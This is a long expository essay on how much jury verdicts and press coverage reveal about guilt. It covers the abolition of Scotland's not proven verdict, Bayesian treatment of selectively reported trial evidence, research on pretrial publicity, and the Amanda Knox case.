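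For the Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research*, 969 members of the public later served as mock jurors after watching a filmed rape or assault trial. Of these, 70% said that a jury should return "not proven" if it thinks the accused guilty but the evidence does not prove it beyond reasonable doubt, and only 12% would have chosen "not guilty". That is closer to Forsyth's reading, although jurors who did choose "not guilty" tended to believe that the accused was innocent, as Dicey would have expected. Some used "not proven" as a compromise, and four of the mock juries that returned it had not discussed its meaning. In a Scottish case, "not proven" therefore suggests guilt somewhat more than "not guilty" does, but it is weak evidence.

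The Scottish Parliament abolished the not proven verdict in its *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025*, which became law at the end of October 2025. The change took effect on 1 January 2026, but the Law Society of Scotland's *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition* (2025) explains that the old rules still apply to a jury trial if the court had read the charges to the jury before that date. In the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict*, the justice secretary supported abolition on the grounds that the verdict was widely misunderstood, had no statutory definition, distressed people who had reported crimes and could leave a stigma on the accused. The Law Society had wanted to keep it as a safeguard against wrongful convictions.

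At the same time, Parliament raised the majority needed for a conviction from eight of the fifteen jurors to ten. Seven jurors may therefore have voted against an older Scottish conviction. The larger majority should make a guilty verdict stronger evidence, but losing the third verdict could weaken it if some jurors who would have chosen that verdict now vote to convict. Chalmers, Leverick and Munro (2025), in an update also called *Beyond doubt*, say that no experiment has directly tested the combined effect of the two changes.

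### Verdicts as evidence in later cases

English civil courts once refused to treat even a conviction as evidence. In *Hollington v Hewthorn* (1943), two cars had collided and magistrates had convicted one of the drivers of careless driving. The owner of the other car sued that driver and his employer and wanted to use the conviction to show negligence. The owner's son, who had been driving it, had since died, so there was little other evidence. The Court of Appeal refused to admit the conviction, reasoning that it showed only another court's opinion and that a civil court could not know what evidence that opinion was based on.

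A court that can hear the witnesses has good reason to prefer their evidence to another court's conclusion. But the magistrates had also heard evidence, and they had applied a stricter standard than the civil court needed. Ignoring their conviction amounts to giving it a likelihood ratio of 1, as though magistrates convicted careful drivers as often as careless ones. The rule also had strange results. In the 1960s Gordon Goody, who was serving thirty years for the Great Train Robbery, sued a newspaper publisher for libel, and the publisher could not use his conviction to prove that he had taken part.

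Parliament reversed the rule for convictions in the Civil Evidence Act 1968. In most civil cases in England and Wales, the court must now accept that a convicted person committed the offence unless somebody proves otherwise on the balance of probabilities. If convicted people sue for defamation over a claim that they committed the crime, their conviction is conclusive proof of guilt for as long as it stands. This stops them from using libel suits to retry their criminal cases, but it does not imply that convictions are never wrong. A newspaper reader doesn't need to protect the courts from repeated lawsuits, so the ordinary civil rule, which allows contrary evidence, is the better model for private belief. The Act does not cover acquittals, and *Hollington* still excludes them as evidence.

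American federal courts are more selective about convictions. Rule 803(22) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a party use an earlier conviction to prove a fact the conviction depended on, if the crime was punishable by more than a year in prison and the conviction followed a trial or a guilty plea. Convictions for minor offences don't qualify, since people often pay a fine instead of fighting the charge. Convictions that follow a plea of no contest, in which a defendant accepts punishment without admitting guilt, don't qualify either. There is no similar rule for acquittals.

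Later courts have a logical reason to treat convictions and acquittals differently. Evidence that proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt also makes guilt more likely than not, but evidence that falls short of that standard may or may not. An acquittal therefore does not settle a civil case. The US Supreme Court relied on this in 1984, when it let the government try to confiscate a man's guns after a jury had acquitted him of dealing in firearms without a licence. Laudan quotes the court as saying that a defendant's acquittal "merely proves the existence of a reasonable doubt as to his guilt".

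Some American courts have gone further and held conduct against defendants who were acquitted of it. In 1997 the Supreme Court allowed judges sentencing a person for one crime to consider another that the jury had acquitted that person of, if the judges found it more likely than not that the person had committed it. In November 2024 the US Sentencing Commission removed most conduct that a federal court has acquitted someone of from the calculation of federal sentencing ranges. Laudan notes that many European countries usually erase the arrest and trial from an acquitted person's record. Such rules settle how the state should treat acquitted people, and a country can adopt them without claiming that everyone it acquits is innocent.

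### The two Simpson verdicts

In October 1995 a Los Angeles jury acquitted the former American football player O. J. Simpson of murdering his former wife, Nicole Brown Simpson, and her friend Ronald Goldman. The victims' families sued, and in February 1997 a civil jury found that Simpson had wrongfully caused Goldman's death and had attacked both victims. It awarded the families $33.5 million, and an appeal court upheld the judgment in 2001. Simpson was never convicted of the killings, and he denied them until his death in 2024.

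The verdicts are consistent because the civil jury applied a lower standard of proof. Someone who heard all the evidence and was 80% confident that Simpson was guilty could have voted with both juries.

The two juries did not hear the same evidence, though. Simpson used his right not to testify at the criminal trial but had to answer questions in the civil case. The civil jury also saw newly discovered photographs in which he appeared to be wearing the same rare type of shoe that had left bloody prints at the scene. So the lower standard may not be the only reason for the different result, and the verdicts alone do not show how much each difference mattered. An outsider can learn from them that the prosecution failed to convince one jury beyond reasonable doubt and that another jury, with more evidence, thought it more likely than not that he did it. Laudan notes that many people watched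 enough of the criminal trial on television to make up their own minds, but that for the great majority of trials, the verdict is the public's main evidence.

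## What news reports of a trial leave out, and how readers judge from them

People who follow a trial usually have only the verdict and a few articles to go on, and they seldom find out what the journalists left out. How much an article should change their minds about guilt depends a good deal on how the journalist chose what to include.

### From a day in court to a short article

Suppose that on the third day of the builder's trial the court sits for five hours. A forensic scientist explains how she found petrol on his jacket. When the defence lawyer cross-examines her, she agrees that her test cannot show when the petrol got there and that he might have spilt it while filling a generator at work. A neighbour remembers a van like the builder's near the warehouse but is unsure of the date. For the last hour the jury waits outside while the lawyers argue about whether it may hear of an old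 conviction. Five hours of talk is roughly 40,000 words. The next morning's newspaper article has 450, about one for every ninety spoken in court.

The petrol will probably make the headline, since it connects a named man to a crime. The generator is harder to fit in because it makes sense only to someone who already knows about the petrol, and the defence may not explain why it matters until the closing speeches two weeks later. A hurried reporter can leave the generator out without writing anything false.

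The order of a trial also favours the prosecution in news coverage. The prosecutor's opening speech tells the whole story, and a reporter can turn it into an article the same afternoon. Cross-examination comes in fragments, and the defence witnesses appear only after the prosecution has finished. By then an editor may have sent the reporter to another story, because few newsrooms can spare someone for weeks. The three articles about the builder might easily cover the opening speech, the petrol and the conviction.

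Many cases get even less attention. Loges, a researcher quoted by Oregon State University, thinks cases with little coverage probably follow a pattern of one story about the crime and another about the arrest. Journalists continue covering a case only if there is controversy, often over the quality of the evidence. Someone who has read only those two stories probably knows little beyond the police account.

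In the United Kingdom, the law further limits what journalists can report. Once the police have arrested someone, the Contempt of Court Act 1981 forbids publishing anything that creates a substantial risk of seriously prejudicing the case. The Act protects fair and accurate reports of what happens in open court, so during a trial journalists mostly keep to those. According to Saving Journalism's *Lucy Letby's Verdict and the Internet's Missing Piece* (2024), publishers may not speculate about guilt or mention past convictions while a trial or retrial is under way, which led *The New Yorker* to block British readers from its online article about Letby, an English nurse convicted of murdering babies. Journalists must also wait until the trial ends to report what lawyers said while the jury was out of the room. So a British article on the third day could mention the generator but not the builder's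 old conviction. It could also be fair and still contain only the prosecution's case, if only the prosecution had spoken that day.

Most of these restrictions end after a conviction, and newspapers then print the background they held back. Readers may learn about the old conviction on the same day as the verdict, when no defence lawyer is there to answer it.

American newspapers can publish far more before a trial, including a confession that the judge later excludes. Readers may therefore know things that the jurors did not, which isn't always a disadvantage. Broughton and Leiter (2021), in *The naturalized epistemology approach to evidence*, explain that courts often exclude relevant evidence because they expect jurors to misjudge its value. An earlier conviction for arson would be some evidence against the builder. But if the police investigated him because of that conviction, it is part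 of why he is on trial, and a reader who starts from the high share of defendants who are guilty has already partly counted it.

### What researchers have found in the coverage

Newspaper coverage of murder cases can be very one-sided. Palo Alto University's *Extra! Extra! Read all about it* summarises a 2018 study in which Shirin Bakhshay and Craig Haney analysed 1,831 articles about 20 California death penalty cases from 1979 to 2005. Each case had between 15 and 381 articles. Journalists relied largely on police and prosecution sources, and the coverage was overwhelmingly negative, with very little in the defendant's favour. It also included material that a court could have kept from the jury.

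These articles are not typical of court reporting. They appeared before the trials, and the researchers chose cases in which the defence had asked to move the trial, as lawyers do when local publicity is bad. Judges moved the trial in six of 19 cases, and in none of those with the most negative coverage. The study therefore shows that reporting can be this bad, but it does not measure how common such reporting is.

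Journalists also choose which verdicts to report. *Truth, Justice, and the Jury*, by the jury researcher Shari Seidman Diamond, compares American magazine coverage of tort cases, in which people sue over harm such as injuries, with court records. The people suing won 85% of the jury trials that five national magazines covered, but 48% of those in court files from the 75 most populous counties. A reader who judged juries by the magazines would have thought them far more generous than they were. These figures cover only civil cases, but journalists' preference for unusual verdicts could also distort readers' picture of criminal trials.

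Some of the verdicts that reach the public never happened. Diamond describes an email listing seven cases, which an experienced lawyer believed and forwarded as useful material for teaching law students. Each case had a date, a place and a plaintiff's name. In one, a burglar got stuck in a garage for eight days, lived on Pepsi and dry dog food, and won half a million dollars from the homeowner's insurer. Diamond's team searched court records, verdict reports and news archives and found none of the seven.

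Reports of real verdicts can mislead through what they omit. Many Americans know the case in which a woman spilt McDonald's coffee on herself, sued and won millions. Diamond lists facts that most news stories left out at least in part. Stella Liebeck, who was 79, was a passenger in a parked car when the coffee caused third-degree burns that needed skin grafts. McDonald's had received more than 700 complaints about coffee injuries in the previous ten years. The jury held Liebeck 20% responsible and cut her compensation from $200,000 to $160,000. It also awarded her $2.7 million to punish the company. The judge reduced that award to $480,000, and the two sides later settled. These facts make the verdict much easier to understand, though they do not prove that the jury was right.

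### Filtered evidence

Evidence is filtered when the person who passes it on has chosen which parts to include. A simplified version of the builder's case shows how much filtering can matter. Suppose the trial produced ten independent items of evidence, each with a 0.6 probability of pointing to guilt if the builder is guilty and a 0.4 probability if he is innocent. An article describes five of the items, and all five point to guilt.

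A reader who takes the article at face value treats the five items as a fair sample. Each has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, and together they give:

1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 7.6

Someone who started with a credence of 50% would end up at 88%, which would be correct if the reporter had chosen the five items at random.

Now suppose the reader knows that the reporter looks for incriminating items and has room for five. The article would look much the same whether five items pointed to guilt or all ten did. All the reader learns is that at least five of the ten were incriminating. The probability of that is 0.834 if the builder is guilty and 0.367 if he is innocent:

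0.834 ÷ 0.367 ≈ 2.3

The credence rises from 50% to only 69%. The article is accurate, and the reader has still learned much less than it seems.

The gap depends on how much of the evidence the article covers. The table assumes a starting credence of 50% and an article that contains only incriminating items.

| Items in the article | Credence if the reporter picked at random | Credence if the reporter picked incriminating items |
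|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 77% | 54% |
| 5 of 10 | 88% | 69% |
| 7 of 10 | 94% | 87% |
| All 10 | 98% | 98% |

Almost any trial could provide three incriminating details, so readers learn almost nothing about guilt when a selective reporter mentions three. A long article leaves less room for selection.

Omissions can also be evidence. If the reporter wanted five incriminating items and printed only four, the other six items must have pointed to innocence. The reader's credence in guilt should then fall from 50% to 31%, even though everything in the article points to guilt.

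The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed this kind of situation in a 1986 paper on relying on information from interested parties. They considered people who cannot lie but can withhold facts, such as a seller describing a product. A buyer who understands the seller's motives and knows what the seller could have disclosed can treat silence as bad news, so the seller gains nothing from it. Buyers who know less generally need competing sources to bring out the facts, and even competition may not be enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality, brought the idea of filtered evidence to a wider audience in a 2007 online essay.

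Newspaper readers know less than Milgrom and Roberts's ideal buyer. They don't know how many items of evidence the court heard, and reporters usually look for striking items, which may not be incriminating. But readers who are unsure how the reporter chose still shouldn't take the article at face value. If a reader thinks the reporter was equally likely to have picked items at random or to have picked incriminating ones, their credence in guilt should rise to only 71%. Random choice would rarely produce five incriminating items in a row, so an article in which everything points the same way is a sign that someone selected the evidence.

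### Several articles from one source

People often feel surer after reading the same thing in several places. Suppose five newspapers print the same article about the builder, bought from one news agency whose reporter sat in court. A reader who treated them as five separate pieces of evidence would count the factor of 2.3 five times and end up with a credence of 98%.

The five newspapers should count as one report because they all printed the same agency article. Once the agency has sent it out, newspapers are as likely to print it if the builder is innocent as if he is guilty, so each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1. Philosophers say that the agency's article *screens off* the copies, meaning that someone who has read it learns nothing more about the builder's guilt from the copies.

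If five reporters each sat through the hearing and their accounts agree, it is unlikely that any of them misheard the scientist, but their agreement doesn't show that she tested the right jacket, because all five depend on her for that. Likewise, agreement among several articles based on one police briefing doesn't show that the briefing was accurate. Readers can sometimes spot a shared source from identical quotations, or from the same facts in the same order.

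The verdict and the articles also draw on some of the same evidence. The jurors heard about the petrol, and it may be why they convicted. A reader who becomes more confident of guilt because of the petrol, and then again because of the conviction, is partly counting the petrol twice.

### How people judge from one side

In the worked example, the reader knows about the filter and corrects for it exactly. *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996) tested whether people correct for missing evidence when they know they have heard only one side. In the first experiment, 137 students at San Jose State University read six short legal cases. Some read both sides' arguments and voted for one side. The others read the background and at most one side's arguments, then guessed how many of twenty people who had read everything would vote for the plaintiff (or the prosecution,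 in criminal cases).

The researchers repeatedly told the guessers that the voters had read both sides, and the lawyers' arguments contained no facts beyond those in the background. Even so, students who had read only the plaintiff's side guessed 12.3 votes on average and those who had read only the defendant's side guessed 9.5, compared with 11.3 for students who had read both.

The gap grew when the arguments were more vivid. In another of the experiments, 203 students watched actors deliver closing arguments of nearly four minutes each. Those who heard only the plaintiff's lawyer predicted 12.6 votes out of twenty, compared with 7.7 for those who heard only the defendant's lawyer and 9.9 for those who heard both.

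Reading only one side also made the students slightly more confident. The researchers asked them for a range they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes. Students who had read one side gave a range 10.4 votes wide, compared with 11.1 for those who had read both, even though the guesses of those who had read both were at least as accurate. Brenner and colleagues think that confidence depends mainly on how consistent the available information is, and one lawyer's account is more consistent than two that contradict each other. If so, a reader may feel surer about the builder after the opening speech than after a full and balanced report.

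The bias was strongest when both sides had good arguments, which is when people who follow trials most need to hear the other side.

Asking readers about the missing side's arguments reduced the bias. In the last experiment, 149 Stanford students read one side of each of two cases, and half of them first had to say whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger. Without the question, the average predictions of students who read opposite sides differed by 7.1 votes out of twenty. With it, they differed by 2.7. The students who were asked expected the missing arguments to be only slightly weaker than the ones they had read, so the bias seems to have come from failing to think about the other side rather than from a low opinion of it.

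Newspaper readers can ask themselves the same question before they make up their minds, but their task is harder, because the students in these experiments had all the facts and lacked only some of the arguments. A reader told only about the petrol cannot work out that there was a generator. They can only assume that the defence had something to say about the petrol, and lower their confidence to allow for it. The experiments also measured how well students predicted other people's votes, not how well they judged who was in the right.

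Early impressions can also affect how people interpret later evidence. HealthDay's *I, the Jury, Could Be Biased* describes two experiments in which people read about a case in stages, saying at each stage which side the new information favoured and which side was winning. Three-quarters of the students, and 85% of 148 people from a county courthouse's jury pool, tilted new information towards the side they already preferred, and they did so more when they were more confident. A person whose first article covered the prosecutor's opening speech may therefore see the neighbour's uncertain memory of a van as support for the prosecution.

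### Publicity and belief in guilt

Psychologists have done many more experiments on pretrial publicity, the coverage that future jurors see before a trial. Typically, some participants read a damaging news story and others read a neutral one, then all read or watch a trial and give a verdict. The Jury Expert (2014) draws on a 1999 meta-analysis by Steblay, Besirevic and colleagues, which combined the results of many studies. It concludes that people who have seen negative publicity are more likely to find the defendant guilty than people who have seen less or none.

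*The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt* combines 98 results and finds that stories against the defendant increase people's belief in guilt, while stories in the defendant's favour reduce it. The size of the effect varies with factors including the crime, the medium, the delay before the verdict and whether the case was real.

In a 2011 meta-analysis, Locatelli, Fulero and Kluwe separated judgments people made before hearing any trial evidence from those they made afterwards. The average correlation between seeing negative publicity and judging the defendant guilty was 0.32 before the trial and 0.16 after it. A correlation of 0.32 is roughly what one would find if 66 of every 100 people who saw the publicity thought the defendant guilty, compared with 34 of every 100 who had not seen it. For 0.16, the numbers would be 58 and 42. Results varied so much between experiments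 that a single study finding no effect, or even the opposite effect, would not be surprising.

So the trial evidence seems to remove about half of the effect. The larger figure better fits people who only read the news, because they never sit through the trial that would correct their first impression. Later articles, if there are any, may partly correct it.

It can be reasonable to think a defendant guilty because of a news story. An accurate report of a voluntary confession, for example, should make readers more confident of guilt. The experiments point to error when a story still affects people after they have heard the full evidence, or when it sways them by upsetting them. In a 1990 study, Kramer, Kerr and Carroll gave some mock jurors factual information, such as the defendant's earlier convictions, and others emotional material about a hit-and-run charge. A delay before the trial weakened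 the effect of the factual information but not of the emotional material.

People also forget where they learned something. Ruva, McEvoy and Bryant found in 2007 that mock jurors who had read news stories about a case were more likely, after deliberating, to mistake details from the stories for evidence from the trial. A newspaper reader could remember that the builder "admitted it" and forget that the claim came from an unnamed police source.

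Coverage of one case can change people's judgment of another. In the early 1980s, Greene and Loftus were running an experiment on eyewitness evidence when their participants suddenly began to convict less often. Many said they had acquitted because of a recent news story about a man released after a victim had wrongly identified him. When the researchers later recruited members of the public, those who had heard of a similar mistake were again less likely to convict. Their caution may be reasonable if the story taught them something true about eyewitnesses, but they may have overcorrected, because the press covers dramatic mistakes far more than routine correct identifications.

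Telling people about bias doesn't reliably help. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2022), in *Trial by Tabloid*, showed participants an educational video about implicit bias, but those who had read publicity about the case still convicted more often and found the defendant less credible. Brenner and colleagues asked students a more specific question, which made them think about the missing side of the case in front of them. That may be why the question worked better than the video, though nobody has shown that it would work on people who have read a damaging news story.

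### Real trials and artificial ones

Cal State Fullerton's *The Jury's Still Out on the Effects of Pretrial Publicity* describes communication scholar Jon Bruschke's view that researchers have greatly exaggerated the effect of publicity. In a 1999 study of all federal murder trials over three years, Bruschke found that juries convicted equally often in cases with heavy publicity and in cases with none, and most often in cases with a little. A later study of murder and bank robbery trials in Atlanta, Los Angeles and Detroit gave similar results.

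Bruschke also argues that people forget the news. In a study by Neil Vidmar, respondents received three front-page stories that named a notorious drug dealer 17 times, and two weeks later only one respondent could recall the name. Real trials often start between six months and two years after the defendant first appears in court, while experimenters usually wait a few weeks at most.

The conviction rates are weaker evidence than they look because publicity was not assigned to these trials at random. A defendant in a famous case may get a better lawyer, which could hide a real effect of publicity on jurors. Bruschke also suggests that publicity may bring defendants more resources. He and his colleague Loges counted articles without separating hostile coverage from friendly coverage. In 2009, Devine and colleagues asked Indiana judges whether there had been significant publicity before a trial.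 They found a link between publicity and verdicts only where the evidence was of moderate strength. This fits the finding of Brenner and colleagues that one-sided arguments have most influence in close cases.

Critics of the experiments argue that mock jurors are too unlike real ones. Broughton and Leiter list their complaints: researchers often use students, give them short written summaries, leave out the jury's deliberation and ask for verdicts that have no consequences. Broughton and Leiter reply that an unrealistic experiment can still give the right answer, as long as its unrealistic features don't change the effect being studied. For example, even if students convict less often than other people, a study of publicity would still be sound if a damaging story raised conviction rates by the same amount in both groups. The psychologist Brian Bornstein reviewed 26 experiments that compared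 students with more realistic jurors. The two groups gave different verdicts overall in only five, and reacted differently to whatever the researchers were testing in only two.

Broughton and Leiter add that most recent simulations use members of the public and videos of mock trials, and that researchers can check the results against surveys, court records and experiments with real juries. They concede that it is still a problem that mock verdicts have no consequences. In 1974 Diamond and Hans Zeisel arranged for mock juries to sit through real trials alongside the actual juries, but the few studies of this kind have had mixed results.

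*Examining pretrial publicity in a shadow jury paradigm* (2014) describes another attempt to close the gap, in which people who were not on the jury followed a real trial. Those who had seen the publicity in their own community reacted much like those who had been given it by the researchers. But Vidmar (2002) argues from real cases in *Case Studies of Pre- and Midtrial Prejudice in Criminal and Civil Litigation* that many experiments model publicity badly, because prejudice also spreads through gossip and more general attitudes. If Vidmar is right, the experiments may understate some of the influences on real jurors.

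Most of these complaints matter less for newspaper readers than for jurors. Real jurors hear days or weeks of evidence, argue with one another and know that someone's freedom depends on their vote. Someone reading about the builder sees a short written summary, decides alone and faces no consequences for being wrong, as does a mock juror in a simple experiment. The experiments still differ from ordinary reading, because participants read assigned material with some care and answer questions about it soon afterwards, whereas people choose their own newspapers and skim the news over several months.

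### Documentaries and long articles

Documentaries usually come out after the verdict, and many of them argue that it was wrong. The experimental evidence on their effects is mostly indirect. *Methodological considerations in pretrial publicity research (1998)* compared videotaped publicity with written publicity. Both biased people relative to a control group, with no significant difference between the two. In 1994, Ogloff and Vidmar compared newspaper stories, video and the two combined, and also found no significant difference, though belief in guilt tended to be highest among people who had seen both. Film may well have some extra effect, but these experiments give little reason to think it works very differently from print.

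Experiments with stories that favour the defence come closer to the typical documentary. Palo Alto University's *Bias in the eye of the beholder* describes a 2020 experiment by Christine Ruva and Anthony Coy with 495 mock jurors in 96 juries, based on the real case of a babysitter charged with murdering a nine-month-old boy. The University of South Florida reports that every jury acquitted when all the jurors had read stories casting doubt on whether the right person was on trial. When all of them had read stories against the defendant, only 38% of the juries convicted. These figures show that doubts about the prosecution can spread through a whole jury, but not which kind of story had more influence, since that depends on how often juries convicted without any publicity. In a 2016 study, Bruschke found an effect for positive publicity but not for negative publicity.

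The same filter applies when a film-maker looks for evidence of innocence. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9 in a convicted person's guilt, which is about what the research on wrongful convictions supports. A documentary then presents five items that point to innocence, out of ten that the jury never heard. As before, each item has a 0.4 probability of pointing to innocence if the person is guilty and a 0.6 probability if not. Taken at face value, the five items reduce the credence from 90% to 54%. If the film-maker was looking for items that point to innocence and would have made the film whenever there were at least five, the credence should fall only to 80%.

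If 90 of 100 convictions are correct and a producer films every case with at least five exculpatory items out of ten, the producer would film about 33 of the correct convictions and 8 of the wrongful ones. All 41 films could be accurate and persuasive, but about four in five would be about guilty people. If film-makers looked for cases with stronger evidence, such as a DNA test that excludes the convicted person, a much larger share of their films would be about innocent people.

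Long magazine articles can also leave out important evidence. For its 2024 article on Letby, *The New Yorker* obtained about 7,000 pages of court transcripts. British followers of the trial had mostly relied on a podcast and daily summaries, which paraphrased the testimony and omitted exhibits. Saving Journalism checked several popular complaints about the article's accuracy and found no clear-cut factual errors but some important omissions. The article, which ran to roughly 13,000 words, did not mention that Letby had taken home 257 hospital handover sheets (the notes nurses use when shifts change), including 21 with treatment notes on babies in the case. It also left out a mother's disputed account of finding her son screaming and bleeding while a nurse stood by.

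Neither omission shows that the article's conclusions were wrong. After the review appeared, its author added a note about a British doctor who described encouraging nurses to take their handover sheets home. Someone who had read only the magazine would not have known about the sheets, and a short report of the prosecution's case might have left out a possible innocent explanation for them.

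## Reading the evidence oneself: the Amanda Knox test

Readers who distrust a journalist's choices can judge the primary evidence themselves. Some then conclude that the court got it wrong. How much weight that conclusion deserves depends on how the evidence they have seen differs from what the jurors saw.

The jurors at the builder's trial hear every witness the judge allows, including those a newspaper would find too dull to report. They also hear the cross-examination, which can change what a piece of evidence means, as it did with the petrol on the builder's jacket. They then discuss the evidence, and twelve people together remember more of a two-week trial than one does. In a 1989 study of mock juries, the psychologist Phoebe Ellsworth found that discussion was good at correcting mistakes about the facts but much worse at correcting mistakes about the law.

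Readers have some advantages over jurors. They may know about evidence that the judge kept from the jury, such as the builder's old conviction. They can look up how petrol tests work, whereas an English juror who researches the case during the trial commits a crime. They can compare what a witness said on the second day with what she said on the eighth. A jury has to decide when the trial ends, but a reader ten years later may have a new DNA test or a second expert's report on the first expert's work.

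### Seeing the witnesses

Jurors also watch the witnesses testify, and appeal courts often give this as a reason for deferring to a jury's findings of fact. If people's faces and voices show whether they are lying, a reader who has only the transcript is missing important evidence.

Experiments suggest that most people are poor at spotting lies this way. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined studies in which about 24,000 people tried to tell lies from truths without training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognised 47% of the lies, but took 39% of the true statements for lies. A listener's impression that the neighbour is lying therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.47 ÷ 0.39, or about 1.2. Someone who was 50% confident that the neighbour was lying should become about 55% confident.

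Bond and DePaulo found that people were better at detecting lies when they could hear the speaker than when they could only see them. They also found that speakers seem more deceptive when they badly want to be believed, which an innocent defendant giving evidence has every reason to want.

A few experiments have compared transcripts with live or recorded speech. In 1968 Norman Maier and James Thurber had people judge staged interviews in which some interviewees were lying. Those who watched and listened were right 58% of the time, while those who only listened or only read a transcript were right about 77% of the time. In 1991 the law professor Olin Guy Wellborn reviewed this and similar research and concluded that ordinary people cannot make good use of a witness's manner and that watching may make their judgments worse.

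These experiments differ from trials in ways that could matter. Most of the liars were students with little at stake, and nobody cross-examined them. Jurors listen to a witness for hours and can check the story against phone records or other witnesses. In experiments that J. Pete Blair, Timothy Levine and Allison Shaw published in 2010, accuracy averaged 75% when people had background knowledge about the situation a speaker was describing, compared with 57% without it. Jurors may therefore spot lies much more often than Bond and DePaulo's average suggests. But this advantage comes from comparing what witnesses say with other facts, which a reader with the full transcript and exhibits can also do. Such a reader misses little besides tone of voice, while someone with three newspaper articles misses most of what the witnesses said.

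### When a verdict adds nothing

Someone who had all the jury's evidence, and could weigh it properly, would learn nothing about guilt from the verdict. The evidence would screen off the verdict, as a news agency's article screens off the newspapers that copy it. Everything the jurors know about the fire comes from the evidence. Suppose the evidence at the builder's trial would persuade 80 juries out of 100. It would persuade the same 80 if he had been asleep at home and the petrol had come from his generator, because the juries would hear the same things. For someone who already knows all the evidence, the guilty verdict therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.8, which is 1.

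The verdict is informative for everyone else because it reflects evidence they haven't seen. Suppose the jury in the simplified version of the builder's trial convicts whenever at least seven of the ten independent items of evidence point to guilt. The table shows three readers who all start with a credence of 50%. The second has seen five items, chosen at random.

| What the reader has seen | Credence before the verdict | Credence after a guilty verdict |
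|---|---|---|
| None of the ten items | 50% | 87% |
| Five items, three of them pointing to guilt | 60% | 85% |
| All ten items, seven of them pointing to guilt | 84% | 84% |

The second reader's evidence was nearly balanced, and the conviction implies that at least four of the five unseen items pointed to guilt, so ignoring the verdict would discard good evidence. The third reader loses nothing by ignoring it and can also use later discoveries. If a new expert report shows that two of the seven incriminating items were worthless, the third reader's credence should fall from 84% to 69%. The verdict cannot count against the report, because the jury never saw it.

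Readers rarely come close to the third row. A ten-day trial can produce about 400,000 words, which would take 27 hours to read at an ordinary speed. The transcript also refers constantly to photographs, maps and recordings that the reader usually doesn't have. Even a reader who has everything can weigh it incorrectly. If two people add up the same figures and get different totals, both have a reason to check their arithmetic, even though neither has evidence that the other lacks. Similarly, a jury's verdict can give a reader reason to suspect a mistake in weighing the evidence, even when it adds no new information about the fire.

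### Getting hold of the record

Courts vary widely in how much they make public. In England and Wales, the Crown Court records its trials, but anyone who wants a transcript normally needs the court's permission and must pay for the typing, which can cost thousands of pounds for a long trial. Judges' sentencing remarks in some prominent cases are free online. Since 2022 the National Archives has also published judgments on a free website, though most come from the higher courts, because a jury trial produces no judgment. For many English cases the best free source is therefore an appeal judgment, which usually summarises the trial but concentrates on the issues under appeal.

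American federal courts keep their documents in an online system called PACER, which charges ten cents a page. A transcript as long as the 7,000 pages *The New Yorker* obtained for its article on Letby would cost $700. Remote users can normally read transcripts 90 days after the court receives them. State courts, which handle most American murder cases, have their own rules.

In countries where judges explain their verdicts in writing, the public can often read a detailed account of the evidence and the court's reasoning. These judgments are closer to the evidence than news reports are, but judges write them to justify a decision, so they too are filtered evidence. They can also appear months after the verdict, when most people have already made up their minds.

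### The murder of Meredith Kercher

Italy's courts reached several different conclusions about the murder of Meredith Kercher, one of the most widely reported cases of recent decades. Kercher, a 21-year-old British student, was killed on 1 November 2007 in the house in Perugia that she shared with other students. One of her housemates was an American, Amanda Knox, whose boyfriend at the time was an Italian student, Raffaele Sollecito. A third person, Rudy Guede, chose a fast-track trial, and a court convicted him in 2008. *Diciannove anni dopo il delitto di Meredith Kercher a Perugia* (Beretta, 2026) reports that he has served his 16-year sentence.

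A panel of two professional judges and six lay people tried Knox and Sollecito. Their part of the murder case took more than five years from the first verdict to the last.

| Date | Court | Decision on the murder charge |
|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | Trial court, Perugia | Convicted both |
| October 2011 | Appeal court, Perugia | Acquitted both |
| March 2013 | Court of Cassation, Rome | Annulled the acquittals and ordered a new appeal |
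| January 2014 | Appeal court, Florence | Convicted both |
| March 2015 | Court of Cassation, Rome | Annulled the convictions and acquitted both for good |

Fabrizi (2026), in *Amanda Knox in centro a Perugia, selfie davanti al tribunale*, dates the first acquittal to 3 October 2011. It allowed Knox to leave prison after four years and go home to the United States. A court in Florence then convicted her in her absence. In the final acquittal, the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest criminal court, formally ruled that Knox and Sollecito had not committed the act. In its reasons, published in September 2015, the court criticised the investigation and found the evidence too contradictory to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

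Knox's conviction for slander followed a separate course. While police were questioning her overnight in November 2007, she signed statements accusing Patrick Lumumba, a local bar owner, of the killing. Lumumba had nothing to do with it. The BBC's *Amanda Knox's rights violated in Italy murder probe, ECHR says* reports the European Court of Human Rights' 2019 ruling on a complaint she had brought in 2013. The court found that she had not had proper access to a lawyer or an interpreter, but rejected her claim that the police had slapped her.

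A later reform let Italy reopen the slander case. OPB's *Amanda Knox re-convicted of slander in Italy over accusations in roommate's murder* (2024) explains that the new court had to disregard the two police-typed statements she had signed at 1:45 and 5:45 a.m., but could consider a note she wrote by hand later that day. The court convicted her again and sentenced her to three years, less than the time she had already spent in prison. Italy's highest court upheld this conviction in January 2025, according to Reuters' *Italy's top court upholds Amanda Knox slander conviction* (2025). Knox's and Sollecito's acquittals of the murder are final, and Knox's slander conviction stands.

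Newspaper readers had known for more than sixteen years about the typed statements, which the court in Florence was not allowed to use. The statements were excluded because they came from an overnight interrogation without a lawyer, which is also a reason to trust them less. A reader who gave them full weight would have been in a worse position to judge the case than the court that ignored them.

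Much of the early coverage was about Knox's manner. Duncan (2017), in *What Not to Do When Your Roommate Is Murdered in Italy*, examines the prejudice against her "strange" behaviour after the killing. A person's manner is weak evidence even when seen in person, and newspaper readers got it from reporters who had picked out the oddest moments.

### What LessWrong's readers thought

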